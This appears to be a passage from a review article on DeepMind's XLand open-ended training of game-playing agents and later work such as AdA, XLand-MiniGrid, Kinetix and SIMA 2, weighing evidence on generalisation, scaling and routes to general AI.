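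The researchers also matched the 13 saved copies of the final agent against one another. Later copies were better at hide and seek, avoided conflict more often, and cooperated more when they played against themselves in a version of chicken, a game in which both players lose out if neither gives way. Avoiding conflict did not reliably earn them more reward. The copies had never trained against each other, so they must have picked up these habits in other tasks.

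### Changing the goal halfway

During training, an agent's goal stayed the same for a whole episode. To test the effect of changing it, the researchers ran 500 simple tasks for one and a half times the normal length. They gave the agent one goal for the first third and another for the rest, and counted only the reward for the second goal. The co-player stood still throughout. The agent did almost exactly as well as when the researchers wiped its memory at the moment of the switch, so its memory of the first goal did not hinder it on the second.

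This goes beyond the training conditions, but the network's design explains much of it. The LSTM's memory never includes the goal, so there is no old goal to forget, and GOAT combines the same memory with the new goal. The paper's appendix also suggests this explanation. The test used only single-predicate goals, so it doesn't show how well the agent would handle a switch between complicated ones.

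### What half an hour of extra training added

Finally, the researchers tested whether the agent could learn a new task quickly. They fine-tuned it on a selection of hand-authored tasks for 100 million steps each, or about 30 minutes, without PBT or dynamic task generation. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch for the same number of steps.

| Agent | Average return as a share of 900 |
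|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| Final agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Final agent after 100 million extra steps | 77% |

The selected tasks were harder for the agent than the hand-authored set as a whole, on which it had averaged 65%. In one of them, Make Follow Easy, the agent went from earning no reward to consistently leading the co-player to the target floor. The paper also reports an average improvement of 340%, which sounds much larger than a rise from 39% to 77%, but an average of percentage gains can be that high if some tasks start from very low scores.

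Agents trained from scratch learned a minority of these tasks, so DeepMind's announcement slightly overstates the result when it says they "cannot learn these tasks at all". The pre-trained agent still had a large advantage, which is some of the strongest evidence in the paper that XLand training produces reusable skills. The extra training was only one two-thousandth of the 200 billion steps reported for the final generation. An agent that can already walk, search and carry things can spend that short time learning what is new in the task.

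The comparison with an agent trained from scratch doesn't show that open-ended training caused the difference. An agent starting from scratch has to learn to walk and grab as well as to solve the task, so almost any competent XLand player would have had a head start. A more informative comparison would have been with an agent trained for just as long on a fixed mix of tasks and then fine-tuned for the same half hour.

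## Has the recipe produced more general agents since, and what does it say about routes to general AI?

Readers of the 2021 results immediately disagreed about how far the recipe would go. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had shared DeepMind's announcement on the forum LessWrong, called the XLand agent "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). GPT-1 was a small language model that OpenAI released in 2018, two years before the far more versatile GPT-3. Kokotajlo expected that an agent comparable to GPT-3 would take two more papers and a few factors of ten more computation.

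One commenter replied that XLand's physics never changes, that its goals use only simple logic, and that the agent often seems to try things until one works. Kokotajlo answered that humans also evolved under a single set of physical laws. He offered to bet that networks ten times larger, trained ten times longer in a version of XLand with richer goal logic, would do decently at those goals. He agreed that the agents didn't seem smart, but said he could easily imagine them improving smoothly with size and variety.

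The commenter replied that an agent that has practised under the same physics for billions of steps has nothing left to learn about it, so the physics adds nothing to the novelty of a test. People have to learn how unfamiliar things behave, as Bronze Age blacksmiths did with metals. A better test would be whether an agent can work out new rules of its world while playing. That would be a much bigger advance than handling new combinations of known predicates.

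A DeepMind researcher, writing in a personal capacity, predicted that the 2021 agents would fail at goals outside XLand's vocabulary, such as moving all the pyramids near each other, and in any world that did not closely resemble XLand. The researcher reasoned that a network can handle changes in features that varied during its training, and that little besides layouts and goals had varied in XLand. The researcher still thought the method could produce useful agents if someone applied it to broader and more realistic worlds.

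Another reader, who had worked on simpler randomised environments, doubted that anyone could afford to do so. Realistic simulators are expensive, and RL agents are good at exploiting their flaws. Even for self-driving cars, a narrow problem, large teams took years to build simulators good enough for training. An agent that starts from nothing also has to learn every aspect of the world by trial and error. XLand's goal grammar is also far too limited to express human values. The reader suggested building a pretrained language model into the agent and giving it goals in ordinary words.

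### An agent that works out hidden rules

DeepMind's direct successor to the 2021 agent addressed the complaint about fixed physics. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, which was trained in an extended world called XLand 2.0. This world kept the terrain, the first-person view and the goals built from predicates, but added "production rules" that differ from game to game. Under one such rule, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube.

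A game can hide some or all of these rules from the agent. If the goal is to hold a purple cube and there isn't one, the agent has to try pairs of objects, and a wrong pair may use up something it needed.

To make such experiments worthwhile, the researchers let the agent attempt each task several times. Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA also receives its latest reward as an input, so it can tell which experiment earned a reward. Training adjusts the network over billions of steps on many tasks, which gives it a way to learn within a few minutes using only its memory. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning.

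With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of the 1,000 generated tasks that the team held out for testing. It kept improving up to 13 trials, although it had never had more than six in training. Its first-trial score matched that of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at zero-shot play. In one hand-authored task, Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA spent its early trials combining objects and sometimes reached a dead end. Once it found the solution, it repeated the solution more efficiently, and after eight trials its score was close to that of a copy that had received extra training.

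The claim in the paper's title rests on 30 hand-authored tasks that human players also attempted. Both AdA and the humans improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply. The comparison is better evidence of the speed of improvement than of skill, because the human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers therefore also plotted each group's results relative to its own best.

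AdA failed at a few tasks that people could solve. One was Spacer Tool, in which the player has to use one object to move another, a situation that XLand 2.0 hardly ever generates. Both this failure and AdA's success with hidden rules fit the prediction that the agents would generalise only across features that varied in training. Gravity, collisions and the controls stayed fixed, and every production rule has the same form, in which a condition makes some objects vanish and others appear. AdA learned to fill in the details of a familiar kind of rule. This is an advance on the 2021 agents, but it only partly answers the commenter, because a blacksmith can't rely on every rule having the same form.

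### What happened when DeepMind scaled it up

Kokotajlo's forecast depended on scale, and AdA provides some evidence on it. The largest version had 533 million parameters, about 150 times the outside estimate for the 2021 agent. Bauer and colleagues varied several quantities separately:

| What they varied | Range | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the Transformer, the network's main part | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Higher, especially with more trials |
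| Effective memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher, especially with more trials |
| Pool of training tasks | 200 million to 25 billion | Higher, especially for the larger network |

The 2021 experiments had not tested the effect of the number of tasks. A later experiment compared two pools, one combining 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games and the other 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The larger pool's benefit was clearest on the tasks where the agents did worst, which supports the idea that variety produces broader ability. But even the smaller pool was enormous, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety an agent needs before it starts to generalise. The researchers also found that simple terrain could limit the benefit of a larger network, however many tasks there were.

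Choosing tasks of the right difficulty again made a large difference. An extended version of the 2021 filter clearly beat random sampling, and prioritised level replay did even better. This method keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and the best it could have earned. As in 2021, the comparison with random sampling does not show whether the changing mix of tasks mattered.

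Other parts of the 2021 method proved unnecessary. The team dropped population-based training and the special early reward, and AdA's network combines the goal with its other inputs without a GOAT module. Imitating a teacher became more important. The network with a 265-million-parameter Transformer did much worse than one with 23 million parameters when trained without a teacher. It did better when the smaller network was its teacher for the first 4 billion steps.

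So Kokotajlo was right that the recipe would keep improving with scale. AdA also acquired something like the ability that had made GPT-3 remarkable, which was to pick up a task from examples in its input without further training. It could even use a demonstration, though it did not copy it perfectly. But it lacked GPT-3's breadth, because it had trained only on coloured shapes in blocky terrain, while GPT-3 had trained on text about almost everything people write about.

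DeepMind's XLand results prompted Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner to write *Proposal: Scaling laws for RL generalization*, which identifies a weakness in the analogy with language models. In RL the complexity of the problem can vary, which they regard as a key difference from language modelling. Smooth improvement with network size in one simulated world therefore gives little idea of how large a network a much richer world would require.

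### When does a generated world run out?

Some of AdA's developers later concluded that it would stop learning, which an open-ended learner is supposed never to do. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. For AdA, the products are successive saved copies of the agent, and the observer tries to predict what each copy can do.

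Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product $T$ after studying everything up to time $t$. The system is novel if a less predictable product always lies further ahead:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if studying more of its history always helps:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

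A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition because the noise never becomes more surprising once the observer has learned its statistics. If the television instead keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it fails the learnability condition, because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

AdA meets both conditions for about a month of training. After that its new abilities begin to level off, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited richness of the task space and the size of the network. They think AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended with ten times more computation. XLand 2.0 has more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks, so AdA clearly did not run out of combinations. To keep such an agent learning, someone has to supply a richer world, which raises the objection about the cost of simulators again.

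### Attempts outside DeepMind

DeepMind has not released XLand's code, so outside researchers had to build their own versions. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) moved XLand's changeable rules and goals to a flat grid that can run millions of steps per second, which made it possible to train a simple agent for a trillion steps. AdA took more than a week to train for 25 billion steps on 64 of Google's processors. At that rate, a trillion steps would have taken at least 40 weeks.

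Even after a trillion steps, the simple agent performed well below the best possible level on the most varied set of tasks. Nikulin and colleagues also removed certain types of goal from training and then tested the agent on them. It did far worse on these than on familiar types, even in the least varied set of tasks. This test is harder than one with new combinations of known predicates, and the hidden goals of XLand-MiniGrid make it harder still. The result shows that a huge amount of varied practice is not enough on its own. It doesn't show that AdA would have failed, because the agent used a plain recurrent network, and Bauer and colleagues had found that such networks did not adapt in XLand 2.0 either.

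Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) at the University of Oxford had more success with a different kind of world. In *Kinetix*, they generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The aim is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from any red ones. The tasks include walking robots, pinball and vehicles jumping gaps. The researchers argue that this range is wider than XLand's, where similar agents always act in similar ways.

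They chose training levels by a simple measure of learnability:

$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level. A level that the agent solves half the time gets the maximum, 0.25, while one that it always or never solves gets 0. The regret-based method that worked best for AdA did no better than random sampling in Kinetix. The principle of matching tasks to the agent's ability carried over from XLand, but the best way of measuring the match did not.

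After 5 billion steps, the agent could solve most of the small hand-made levels zero-shot. It solved fewer of the medium ones, and on the large ones it improved slowly and unevenly. Fine-tuning usually worked much better than training from scratch. In a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its target to gain speed for a jump. An agent trained only on that level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent succeeded about 5% of the time without having seen the level, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable.

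Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only two of their 74 hand-made levels. They also note that their generator could in principle have produced any of these levels, so the test stays within the space of tasks the agent trained on. Within those limits, Kinetix confirms that practice on random tasks can help an agent solve a problem that direct training fails to solve.

### Starting from a model that already knows things

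By 2025 DeepMind, now called Google DeepMind, had built SIMA 2, a generalist game-playing agent, much as the LessWrong reader had suggested (SIMA Team, 2025). The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a version of Google's pretrained language and vision model, and trained it further on commercial video games such as Valheim and No Man's Sky. Most of the additional data was recordings of people playing. The agent receives the screen image and instructions in words or images, and outputs text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

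| | XLand agent (2021) | AdA (2023) | SIMA 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Blank network, with a teacher in later generations | Blank network with a teacher | Pretrained Gemini model |
| Main source of experience | Its own play | Its own play | Human play, then some of its own |
| Form of the goal | Logical formula | Logical formula | Ordinary language and images |
| Source of reward | Exact check by the simulator | Exact check by the simulator | Gemini's estimate, during self-improvement |
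| New in the tests | Layouts and games | Layouts, games and hidden rules | Whole video games and generated worlds |

SIMA 2 faced much broader novelty than the XLand agents did. The researchers kept ASKA, a Viking survival game, and a research version of Minecraft out of its gameplay training. Both games have their own graphics, menus and mechanics. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent completes far more tasks in these games than its predecessor, SIMA 1.

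The announcement also reports that SIMA 2 has closed much of the gap to human players, but that comparison covers the games it trained on. For the two unfamiliar games, the published chart compares only SIMA 1 and SIMA 2. Minecraft is not entirely unfamiliar, since Gemini had learned from material about it, which is plentiful online. The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could turn that knowledge into action. ASKA, which first became available in June 2024, is the better test of a new game.

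Google DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive 3D scenes from a text description or an image. It reports that the agent oriented itself and took sensible steps towards its goals, but this assessment was qualitative. Generated worlds could remove much of the work of building simulators by hand if they become accurate enough, but they could also teach an agent physics that is subtly wrong.

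Like XLand, SIMA 2's later training uses varied tasks that grow with the agent's ability and trains agents over successive generations. Gemini proposes tasks and estimates how well the agent has done, and the recorded attempts become training data for the next generation. The agent can therefore improve in a new game without more human demonstrations. XLand could check exactly whether a goal had been met, whereas Gemini has to judge whether the agent followed the instruction. This allows far more kinds of goal, but it also means the agent can be rewarded for a failed attempt when Gemini judges wrongly.

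Julian Togelius, a games and AI researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* and noted that earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the agent still has trouble with long tasks, precise control and complex scenes, and remembers only a short stretch of play. The older agent AdA could learn from more than half an hour of attempts when researchers lengthened its training episodes and memory, so SIMA 2 is not ahead in every respect.

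### Experience or inherited knowledge?

The 2021 results encouraged people who believed that general intelligence could come from experience alone. One forum reader saw them as support for "reward is enough", the hypothesis that maximising reward in a rich environment can produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. XLand is weak evidence for this, because DeepMind's agents learned nothing useful in that environment from ordinary reward alone.

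The AI researcher Jeff Clune proposed a more specific route in 2019. In his "AI-generating algorithms", learning systems would take over the design of networks, learning methods and training environments. Bauer and colleagues present AdA as combining two parts of this programme, because it learns how to learn while an automatic process selects its tasks. Clune later worked on SIMA 2, which gets much of its knowledge from human data.

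Hughes and colleagues argue that training on human data and open-ended search each make up for a weakness in the other. A model trained on a fixed collection of human data can't keep producing anything new to an observer who has learned what the collection contains. An open-ended search can go on forever without finding anything people care about, but a model trained on human data can steer it towards what is interesting. They suggest letting such models set their own tasks, use the web as an environment and learn from the results. They also predicted in 2024 that scaling up training on passive data would soon stop bringing large gains, but their argument for combining the two methods doesn't depend on that prediction.

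The opposing view is that general capability comes mostly from human data, and that practice in simulated worlds mainly teaches a model to use what it has already learned. SIMA 2 fits this view well. It can follow an instruction to find a campfire in an unfamiliar game because Gemini had already learned what a campfire is, which practice with XLand's simple shapes would not have taught it.

But the published comparisons don't show how much of SIMA 2's generality comes from Gemini. The SIMA Team contrast their agent with brittle agents trained from scratch, citing work from 2017 rather than AdA. SIMA 2 also differs from SIMA 1 in its training data, its range of games and its core model. A fairer test would train the same Gemini model on one game, on three and on all of them, and compare the results in ASKA. If one game were nearly enough, most of the generality would have come from pretraining.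 If the scores kept rising with every added game, the variety that DeepMind pursued in XLand would still matter for a pretrained agent.
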